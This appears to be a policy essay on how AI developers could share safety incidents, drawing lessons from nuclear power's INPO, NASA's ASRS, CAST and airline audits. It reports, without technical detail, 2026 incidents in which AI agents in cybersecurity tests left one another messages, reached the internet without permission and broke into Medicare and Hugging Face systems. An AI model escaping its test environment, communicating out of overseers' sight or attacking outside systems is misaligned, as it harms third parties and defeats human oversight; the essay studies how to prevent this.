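OpenAI made its own discovery in late May, 24 days before the Medicare break-in and more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Both were incidents at OpenAI, so the information only had to reach the right people inside the company. Telling rivals might still have helped. Anthropic might have begun searching its transcripts in late May instead of late July. Somebody at another company might also have asked OpenAI what it had done about the message board, which could have brought the matter to the attention of OpenAI's leaders.

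The later signals needed an even simpler response. If OpenAI had stopped its cybersecurity tests on 27 June, or had not resumed them after 5 July, until it understood why agents were getting online, the attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly not have happened. Nobody outside the company knew anything about the problem that OpenAI did not. The company could have used a firm rule that unauthorised internet access stops the test, so that on-call staff did not have to decide alone. A shared body could set that rule for all its members. The rule would also cause many pointless stoppages, because unexpected connections often come from badly configured machines.

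OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July shows how quickly a warning can prompt action. Two days later, Anthropic began a review that it says was prompted by the disclosure, found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. All the break-ins with known dates had already happened by then, so the warning uncovered past incidents but did not prevent them. It may also have drawn attention because it concerned a spectacular attack on a well-known company. A confidential note in May about agents leaving one another messages might have gone unread.

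A warning also needs someone to receive it promptly. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, four weeks after recording the break-in, using an address meant for security tips from the public. According to Information Age, staff saw the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check, and word reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email. A shared body would need a staffed channel and named contacts at each member, or its alerts could be delayed for days in the same way.

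### What the law required developers to report

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines reporting rules in American states and the European Union. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires incident reporting, but state officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold, even though agents had attacked dozens of another company's servers.

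The European rules did better at getting the attack reported, since OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But those rules do not require an independent investigation, and developers do not routinely have to share the lessons with one another. An EU regulator could therefore know about a dangerous fault that engineers at a rival company were still running into.

GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers' own announcements and the companies that agents had attacked. Several of its paper's seven recommendations closely fit the events of May to July. One is mandatory reporting of near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. On a broad reading, that would have included the unauthorised internet access in May, before any outsider was harmed.

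The paper also recommends more reliable ways to identify whose agent is responsible for an attack, which would have helped Hugging Face in the days when it knew only that some AI agent had broken in. Developers would have to preserve specified data for investigators, and sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would lead to an independent investigation. Governments would pilot "safe harbor" arrangements, a form of protected reporting, to encourage early and candid reports. Developers would have to plan repairs, authorities would check that the repairs were made, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry.

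A duty to report near misses would still depend on someone recognising one. The OpenAI team that saw the message board in late May did not get its significance across to the company's own security leaders, so it might not have reported it to the government either. A precise trigger such as "any agent that reaches the internet without permission" would help, because it leaves less room for judgement than "any serious safety event". But precise triggers also produce many reports, and a regulator with a small staff could miss the important one among thousands. Sharing lessons is therefore at least as important as the duty to report, because engineers at other developers can recognise a problem that an official would overlook.

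### Australia's Rapid Review

The Medicare break-in led the Australian government to order a Rapid Review by several of its agencies. On 10 November 2026 the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but Bot Mutiny reports that the government did not release the findings behind them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the privacy harm as minor, and the government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

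The third recommendation asks the government to consider requiring safety reports, with deadlines, on misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents involving agents. A deadline would have applied to the four weeks when OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in but had not told the agency. It could not have shortened the previous eight weeks, when OpenAI had not yet found the incident in its records.

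The fourth recommendation is that the government explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as protection for developers that disclose them. The model is Australia's existing "limited use" protection. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, explains that such protection would restrict when the authorities can use volunteered information as evidence against the developer that disclosed it. The agent's failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, shortly before it entered the Medicare portal, is the sort of near miss that a developer might report with this protection but otherwise keep to itself.

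The eighth recommendation, by contrast, is that officials consider new criminal penalties, including an offence for a company whose model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors could use a file of near-miss reports to help prove that the company had known about the danger. The threat of prosecution gives developers a stronger reason to prevent harm, but also a reason to write less down. Australia could both protect near-miss reports and create the offence if the protection covered the report itself and left prosecutors free to use evidence they had gathered elsewhere.

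The government has not said whether it will. It plans to introduce a law in 2027 with a new regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman points out that the announcement does not mention limited-use protection, although a parliamentary committee had also recommended expanding it. The firm adds that the announcement does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The government's six proposed duties include rapid notification of the Australian authorities and independent evaluation of models. None requires a developer to warn its competitors, so a rival with the same fault would have to wait for the regulator or the developer to pass the warning on.

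## Nuclear power and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Some of OpenAI's staff knew in May 2026 that agents were passing messages to one another, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not. In the 1970s, a warning in the American nuclear industry similarly failed to reach the people who needed it, though that warning had to pass between companies. The utilities responded by founding a shared safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which still inspects every nuclear plant in the country.

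### The warning before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A misleading gauge led the operators to believe the reactor had too much water, so they cut off the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only about 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes, before it did any serious harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to send clearer instructions to the owners of similar reactors.

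Those instructions had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania by 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open there in the same way. The operators misread the same kind of gauge and cut back the cooling water, and part of the core melted. The accident cost billions of dollars in damage, cleanup and lawsuits, according to *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996).

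A presidential commission led by John Kemeny investigated the Three Mile Island accident and told the industry to set and police its own standards as well as obey stricter federal ones. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Within about a year, every American utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined.

### How INPO reviews a plant

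Each plant hosts a peer review about every two years. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes the process in detail, because the commission wanted to know whether the oil industry could copy it. Each review team has about 20 members. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest work at other utilities and join for that one visit. INPO pays salaries comparable to the industry's, so it can hire people who know as much as the staff they inspect.

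The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and one or two more weeks writing up its findings and reviewing them with INPO's president. On site, its members watch people at work and put control-room crews through simulated emergencies. They judge the plant against standards INPO wrote with the industry, which often require more than the law does. The utility must respond to each weakness with a plan to fix it, and the next team checks whether the plan worked.

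INPO then rates the plant from 1, which is excellent, to 5, which means its safety margin has shrunk substantially. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1 and 10–15% had a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in private and reveals every site's rating. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. One chief executive described the effect as getting "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

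Between visits, plants share reports of incidents, whereas in 1977 nobody had made sure that other plants learned from the one at Davis-Besse. Plants submit more than 2,000 reports a year, or 30 to 40 from each station, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). When one station found damage in an emergency diesel generator, other stations could inspect their own generators before they failed. After the most serious events, INPO issues recommendations that every plant must evaluate and act on. Review teams check the results, and one team found a transformer that was likely to fail catastrophically.

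INPO also manages the accreditation of training programmes, but a separate board makes the decisions. Each of the board's panels has five members, at most two of them from utilities. In 2006 the board renewed 148 of 160 programmes and put the other 12, at two stations, on six months' probation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, accepts accreditation as a way to meet its own training rules, so this part of INPO's work has legal force.

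The ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it insures. It covers damage to a plant, decontamination and the cost of interrupted power. NEIL's staff can read the ratings at INPO's office, and NEIL charges well-rated sites less. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably risk losing its insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

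### Why competitors accepted inspection

The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that utilities supported the system because they feared one another's accidents. Before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "independent barony". After the accident, they realized that the public and politicians would blame the whole industry for its worst member's failure. A well-run utility therefore had a reason to care how a badly run one trained its operators, and to accept inspection so that the other would be inspected too.

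Later events support the premise. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, notes that the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 stalled an expected nuclear revival in the United States and spurred Germany to close its plants. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews, which are good evidence of how people in the industry understood the pressure on them, but not of how many accidents that pressure prevented.

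A utility that feared accidents at other companies' plants could still hope to save money on safety at its own, so INPO needed a way to influence members that ignored its advice.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest early case was Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a history of INPO's warnings. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988).

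| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the company's two top executives |
| December 1985 | INPO returns early and rates the plant 5. Management is defensive |
| April 1986 | Pate meets the two executives privately |
| October 1986 | After some improvement, INPO rates the plant 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut because operators have been sleeping on duty |
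| August 1987 | INPO warns a committee of the board that the company's approach has not changed |
| September 1987 | INPO rates the plant 5 again |
| January 1988 | Pate asks the company to show his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC |

INPO's private warnings failed to fix the problems at Peach Bottom for 27 months. *Changing Business as Usual* says that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, but the plant ran for 15 months after its first 5. The NRC had also been pressing the company, and the NRC's chairman had met privately with the company's chief executive in November 1986.

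Accounts differ on what led to the shutdown. *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the NRC's order. According to Pate's letter, the crucial reports came from six General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional. They told the utility's management first and went to the NRC when that did no good. INPO had identified low standards and weak supervision, but people who worked night shifts with the operators were better placed to see them sleeping.

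INPO had more influence once the plant was shut and losing money. The company wanted to treat the affair as a problem with its operators, but Pate argued that head office was responsible, and a five-person industry panel agreed. The NRC also agreed, and Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reports that the NRC's chairman severely rebuked the executives in public. Several of them eventually lost their jobs.

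The plant stayed shut until 1989, which cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Other utilities concluded that INPO had real power, but in this case much of that power came from the regulator's ability to close the plant. Sleeping on duty later became a sustained practice at Peach Bottom again, this time among security officers, and led to an NRC finding in 2008, according to *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry.

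### Did INPO make plants safer?

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic scrams a year. These rapid emergency shutdowns of the reactor strain the equipment and can set off further failures. By 2007 most plants had none. Over the same period, the median plant's output rose from about 63% of its maximum to more than 91%. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents each fell to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

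David and colleagues tested whether the early part of this improvement was real or due to changes in how the plants ran. They studied 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991. Their model gives the risk of an unplanned outage after *t* days of running as

*h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(a + bx)*

Here *h₀(t)* is the usual pattern of risk as a run goes on, and *x* covers circumstances such as the time since the last refuelling. Each plant has its own value of *a* for each of three periods: before 1980, from 1980 to 1985, and from 1986 to 1991. If a plant's *a* fell by 0.69 from one period to another, its risk of an outage halved.

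The risk fell substantially, but mostly after 1985. It fell most at plants that had been unusually prone to outages before Three Mile Island, and most of the others showed no significant change. Pressure from chief executives on the worst performers would produce this pattern, though part of it could also be the ordinary recovery that tends to follow a bad run.

The study cannot separate INPO's influence from the NRC's. All 47 plants belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC, so there was no comparison group. The timing does not help much, because INPO developed its ratings in the 1980s and the NRC kept several plants shut for years in the late 1980s. Both organisations pushed for better training, and the number of full-scale control-room simulators at American utilities rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988. David and colleagues describe the safety effort as led by the NRC.

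Separate evidence suggests that government scrutiny matters. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events, after allowing for many other differences. INPO acknowledges that replacing steam generators, whose tubes had often leaked, also helped improve performance.

Changes of ownership came too late to explain the safety gains of the 1980s, but they may have added to later ones. From the late 1990s, utilities sold or transferred about half of American reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, compared these reactors with the rest and estimated, though imprecisely, that the change led to 17% fewer unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, 46% fewer fires and 35% fewer serious enforcement actions. *Market deregulation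 and nuclear safety* corrected several problems with the data and methods in this line of research and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns. Those effects disappeared when the analysis left out 2008 and 2009.

If the new owners did run safer plants, INPO membership cannot explain the difference, because both groups were members. Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners took more care because they lost revenue whenever a plant stopped. She adds that this incentive depends heavily on a regulator that can close unsafe plants.

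Camacho mentions one attempt to isolate INPO's contribution, a 1998 modelling exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output to INPO. A model can show that such an effect is plausible, but it cannot make up for the missing comparison group. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that INPO helped, but it does not show how much of the improvement would have happened under the NRC alone.

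### What peer review missed

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck open in 1977, found that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressurised water. The industry had known since the early 1980s that such leaks could corrode reactor parts, and both INPO and the NRC had increased their oversight in response. Peer review, incident sharing and federal inspection all failed to stop the damage before it reached that point.

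INPO blamed a weak safety culture. Its recommendations to every American plant included a case study for managers and a search for abnormal readings that staff could not explain. In 2003 it also began specialised visits to look for this kind of corrosion. These measures were sensible, but INPO had been making similar visits for steam generators since 1996 and extended them to leaks of this kind only after the near miss.

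The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended peer review to other countries after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The Fukushima accident in 2011 exposed the limits of its reviews. The plant's owner had not prepared for a tsunami as large as the one that flooded its backup power, and WANO's reviewers had concentrated on how staff ran a plant rather than whether its design could survive such an event. Later that year, WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews that would also cover emergency preparedness, severe accidents and some questions of design. Reviewers who share the industry's assumptions can overlook the same hazard at every plant.

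### The secrecy of the ratings

INPO keeps its plant reports and ratings from the public. It shares lessons with all members without naming the plant, and members try to keep its documents out of lawsuits. This confidentiality encourages engineers to be candid with visiting colleagues.

Outsiders have little way of knowing whether INPO's reviewers had given Davis-Besse low marks before 2002. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. INPO could publish more without naming individual mistakes, as airlines' shared safety audits do by producing a public list of the carriers that passed.

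Secrecy is less dangerous when a regulator makes its own inspections. INPO meets the NRC four times a year, tells it about serious problems at particular plants, and must make sure members report any defect the law requires them to. But a regulator can come to rely too much on the industry's body. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), from an American watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. In 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, justified a plan for fewer inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC withdraws too far, INPO will lose some of the backing that made it effective at Peach Bottom.

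### Which conditions hold for AI developers

AI developers share a reputation to some extent. After an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the government proposed a law for the whole industry. Expertise is also scarce in AI, as it was in nuclear power. AI developers could afford a body on INPO's scale. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million for each of the 104 US reactors.

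AI developers have weaker incentives than nuclear plant owners to follow a shared safety body's advice. An emergency shutdown costs a plant's owner roughly $10 million, according to Jeff Place, an INPO executive whom Camacho interviewed, so advice that prevents one pays for itself. An AI developer that stops a test loses time, while other people bear much of the damage from a break-in. The United States also has no agency that can close a frontier developer's test environment as the NRC closed Peach Bottom, so a developer could be embarrassed at a meeting of chief executives and still not change its practices.

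Competition is another difference. When INPO began, most utilities had regional monopolies and few secrets to protect from one another. Cooperation continued after deregulation. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an expert from the power company Exelon who spent a week helping a plant owned by its competitor Entergy. But both companies sold the same product, electricity, and an expert could improve a rival's operations without revealing a new design.

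New reactor companies, which do have designs to protect, are a closer match for AI developers, and they have been slower to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers, though some of the others said they might join later. *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that INPO is negotiating non-disclosure agreements with some reactor developers just so they can talk. An AI body would probably need such agreements from the start.

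The number of members also matters. In INPO's closed meetings, one failing chief executive faced about 25 others. A body with three members would depend on each for a large part of its budget and staff, and would struggle if one left.

INPO's timetable would also be too slow for AI. Plants change little in the two years between reviews, but AI developers replace their models every few months. Plants typically report an event within 50 days. If OpenAI had taken 50 days to report its agent's unauthorised internet access of 26 May 2026, other developers would have heard on 15 July, two days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. An AI body would need to send alerts within days and review developers' monitoring and test environments continuously.

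### A mutual insurer for AI

Insurance might supply some of the pressure to be careful that AI developers now lack. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance makes firms more careful. Insurance alone tends to make them less careful, because a firm that will not bear a loss has less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices more than offset this effect.

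Trout sees the most room for improvement where catastrophic accidents hurt people other than a firm's customers. Customers do little to punish firms for such accidents, and a firm may not have enough money to pay for the damage. Trout proposes that governments require the largest AI developers to insure against catastrophes, under rules that favour one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up an insurer that covered only that developer. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, which has an interest in the idea but did not fund the research.

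A single mutual would avoid a common problem in insurance, where competing insurers underprice a risk to win customers. Its members would share the losses, so they would also have a reason to watch one another. But NEIL can base its premiums on INPO's ratings and on decades of experience with similar plants. An AI mutual would have no comparable ratings and almost no record of catastrophic losses, so it would need some form of peer review before it could charge a careless developer more.

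NEIL also covers plant owners' own losses, which they would want to insure anyway. AI developers would have little reason to insure against harm to outsiders unless the law made them pay for that harm, and Trout does not expect a suitable insurer to emerge without government intervention.

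## Aviation's confidential reports, pooled data and shared audits

American airlines, like the nuclear utilities, began pooling safety information after a warning stayed inside one company. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood an air traffic control instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

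The crash led to a confidential reporting system for individuals. Later, government and industry formed a joint team to rank the causes of accidents, and airlines agreed to accept one another's results from a common safety audit.

### Why NASA collects the reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. Few pilots would readily report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA, the space agency, cannot punish pilots, so the FAA pays it to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has done since April 1976.

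The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the terms. The FAA will not ask NASA for a report that could identify anyone, and may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
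- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the reporter in violation during the previous five years.
- The reporter sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

NASA stamps the date on the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and sends the strip back as proof of when the report was filed. It keeps no copy. The protection does not cover reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

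ASRS protects individuals, while the limited-use protection proposed in Australia would cover a company that discloses an incident. A system like ASRS would have given the OpenAI staff who saw the agents' message board in May 2026 a way to report it without first persuading a manager.

### From report to alert

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts, who are drawn from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, may telephone the reporter for more detail. If a report describes a hazard, they remove anything that identifies the people involved and alert an organisation that can deal with the hazard. They also combine reports of the same event, add the most useful ones to a public database, and destroy the originals.

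One ASRS alert in 2023 concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standards, but that it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake the closed pavement for a taxiway. The airport could have refused, because ASRS has no power to order a repair.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. NASA says ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. In 50 years it has collected over 2.3 million reports and issued about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. A near-miss system for AI would need the same kind of expert readers, since most reports would not call for urgent action.

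As with AI incidents, the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic kept most aircraft on the ground. At British Airways, which had its own non-punitive system, annual reports rose from 2,500 in 1992 to over 8,000 in 1999 as staff came to trust management, according to *The interaction of private and public regulatory governance*. NASA also does not verify the reports it receives (NASA's *ASRS Database Online*).

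NASA credits ASRS reports with contributing to several lasting changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight. ASRS has clearly brought hazards to the attention of people who could fix them, but NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

### How government and industry choose what to fix

Two crashes in 1996, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, killed 340 people and alarmed the American public. In January 1997, Boeing, the airlines' trade association and the pilots' union set up a joint strategy team (Bozin, *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*). The next month, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years (Matthews, *A Stellar CAST*, 2007). Industry and government then began working together in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST).

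CAST sorts past accidents into types, such as loss of control in flight or flying a working aircraft into the ground, and ranks the types by fatality risk. If accident *i* killed *dᵢ* of the *nᵢ* people on board, the fatality risk over *N* flights is

*R = (d₁/n₁ + d₂/n₂ + …) / N*

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 accidents that together amount to 13.9 "full planeloads". A crash that kills everyone on board counts as one full planeload, whatever the size of the aircraft, and a crash that kills a quarter of those on board counts as 0.25. Many of the 65 accidents destroyed an aircraft but killed few people or none.

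Specialists from the member organisations then study accidents of one type and estimate how much risk each possible fix would remove. Suppose one type accounts for 30% of the total risk, a warning device would prevent half of those accidents, and 80% of flights will carry the device. The expected reduction is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 12% of the total risk. CAST can weigh that against the cost and later check how many airlines have adopted the fix. Adoption is voluntary unless the FAA makes a rule requiring it.

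Accidents are now too rare to show quickly whether a fix is working, so CAST also uses data from ordinary flights. The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) draws on flight recorders and staff reports, which can show how often crews approach a runway too fast or hear a terrain warning. Each airline keeps its data on a server at its own headquarters. Analysts query these servers remotely and get answers without identifying details. An airline can compare its rate of bad approaches with the industry's without seeing any rival's records.

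AI developers could copy this design. Each could keep its agents' transcripts on its own machines and answer a shared question, such as how many runs in the past week included an unauthorised network connection. The others would learn how common the problem was without finding out how anyone trained a model.

Airlines have worried about who holds their data. British Airways ran a data exchange for several carriers until 2001, when it handed the exchange to the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' global trade association, because it feared legal trouble if another carrier's data became public. In 2014 the European Union decided to create a public system, and IATA objected that a duty to pass voluntary reports to the authorities would make people less willing to report. *The interaction of private and public regulatory governance* records that the European regulator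 responded by planning to follow the ASIAS design, at an estimated cost of $200 million.

### The 83% fall in fatality risk

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the fatality risk of American commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. This suggests that the industry met the White House commission's goal, but that goal was for the rate of fatal accidents, which can change by a different amount. Three crashes that each kill a tenth of the people on board count as three fatal accidents but only 0.3 of a planeload of deaths. The statistician Arnold Barnett notes that experts disagree on the best measure of the risk of flying (2007, in *Measure for Measure*).

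The FAA credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". One of the most important changes was equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. As of February 2009, no aircraft with a working unit of the modern type had ever flown into terrain, according to AeroSafety World (2009). CAST promoted this equipment, but the FAA also required it, so CAST deserves only part of the credit for the lives the equipment saved.

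Flying was also becoming safer everywhere. Barnett and a colleague found that the worldwide risk of dying on a flight has fallen by about 7% a year for decades (MIT's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*). At that pace, the risk falls by about 52% in ten years. The American risk fell by 83%, which is some evidence that CAST and the new American rules reduced risk beyond the worldwide trend.

It is weak evidence, because a few crashes determine the result. The programme began after an unusually bad year, and the period the FAA used ended just before February 2009, when a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo and killed 50 people. CAST probably sped up an improvement that was already under way, but it is impossible to tell from the figures by how much.

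CAST's next goal was to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the design of the airspace had posed an "intolerable risk". Existing flight data had shown the danger. Investigators counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had been less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. The authorities closed the helicopter route only after the crash. Collecting data on near misses did not help while nobody was responsible for acting on that pattern.

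### One audit for many airlines

Airlines often sell seats on one another's flights, so they want to know that their partners are safe. In the 1990s each airline inspected its partners separately, using its own standards. IATA estimated that this duplication cost airlines over $3 billion during the decade.

The IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) replaced many of these inspections with a single audit. Every two years, auditors check an airline's flight operations, maintenance, training, cargo handling and management against a common manual of 916 standards (IATA, 2026). The airline must correct any failings before it can join, or stay on, a public register. Other airlines can read the full audit report if the audited airline agrees. By November 2019, auditors had completed 2,692 audits and IATA had received more than 10,930 requests for the reports, or about four per audit (IATA, 2019).

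Airlines were slow to join, and auditors completed only 39 audits in 2004. That autumn the FAA said it would accept an IOSA audit in place of an American airline's own inspection of a foreign partner, which gave foreign carriers a commercial reason to take part. IATA later made the audit a condition of membership, and 23 airlines lost their membership as a result. As of May 2026 the register listed 449 airlines, including 94 outside IATA.

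An AI audit could spread in the same way if banks, hospitals and cloud companies agreed to accept one inspection of a developer instead of each sending its own questionnaire. Safer practice would then help a developer win customers, an incentive that INPO's peer reviews could not offer utilities with regional monopolies.

An audit every two years cannot replace an airline's own checks. Audits by IATA and the US Department of Defense found Colgan Air's internal evaluation programme ineffective. According to AeroSafety World (2010), the NTSB was concerned that a better programme might have caught problems in the pilots' training records. IATA has since made auditors examine how well each airline audits itself, and has begun to focus audits on each airline's main risks. In 2025 it carried out 229 of these risk-focused audits, which checked fewer standards than conventional audits but found twice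 as many failings on average.

### Are audited airlines safer because of the audit?

Audited airlines have fewer accidents than unaudited ones. The table gives accidents per million flights, from IATA, IATA (2023) and IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026). IATA has revised its definition of an accident over the years, so the rows are not exactly comparable.

| Period | Audited | Unaudited | Unaudited rate divided by audited rate |
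|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2005, as of 2023 | 1.40 | 3.49 | 2.5 |
| Mid-2019 | 0.75 | 1.34 | 1.8 |
| 2022 | 0.70 | 2.82 | 4.0 |
| 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 | 2.6 |

IATA takes this record as proof that its standards improve safety. But airlines choose whether to apply, and only those that meet the standards get on the register. A rich, well-run airline with new aircraft is more likely to pass, and would have had few accidents anyway. This is selection bias, in which differences that already existed between the two groups of airlines can be mistaken for an effect of the standards. Expelling the weakest 23 members would have lowered the membership's average accident rate even if no airline had become safer.

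Aircraft type is one such difference. IATA acknowledges that unaudited carriers fly mostly turboprops, which are propeller aircraft, while audited carriers fly mostly jets. In 2025, turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.03 for jets.

IATA's figures imply about 3.7 million turboprop flights that year, and about 8.2 million flights by unaudited airlines in total. If unaudited airlines had made all the turboprop flights, and every flight had carried the average risk for its type, unaudited airlines would have had about 2.4 accidents per million flights and audited airlines about 1.0, close to the actual figures. The assumption is extreme, because some audited airlines fly turboprops too, and turboprops may have a high accident rate partly because of who flies them. Even so, the calculation shows that the raw gap could come mostly from differences in their fleets.

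Other figures show lower accident rates among audited airlines. From 2021 to 2025, IATA's members, all of which are audited, had 1.16 accidents per million turboprop flights, compared with 3.70 for all airlines. The difference was smaller for jets, at 0.78 compared with 0.98. Neither comparison adjusts for where the airlines fly. In 2025 the accident rate for all aircraft was 7.86 per million flights in Africa and 0.16 in North Asia, and airports, weather and national regulators differ between regions as much as airlines do (IATA (2026)).

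A fairer test would follow the same airlines before and after their first audit and compare them with airlines from the same region, flying similar aircraft, that joined the audit program later. IATA does not adjust its published rates for these differences, so they do not show how much the audit itself contributes. An AI safety body could avoid this problem by recording each developer's mishaps for some months before its first inspection.

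### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an old design. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's consent.

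Another Lion Air crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the previous night, and landed safely after switching off the motor that MCAS used to move part of the tail. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that the crew's log entry did not mention that they had switched off the motor or that a stall warning had continued through the flight. As a result, the mechanics and the next crew did not know how serious the problem had been. No industry-wide system could have circulated a warning overnight, but a fuller log entry might have kept the aircraft on the ground.

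Boeing sent airlines a bulletin soon after the crash, on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency order the next day. Both gave instructions for pilots to follow if the aircraft pushed its own nose down, but neither named MCAS. Boeing described the MCAS software to airlines a few days later. Every operator of the 737 MAX, including Ethiopian Airlines, had this information four months before the second crash.

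Boeing did not share everything it knew about safety problems with the 737 MAX. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Boeing had also known since 2017 that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft, but it did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

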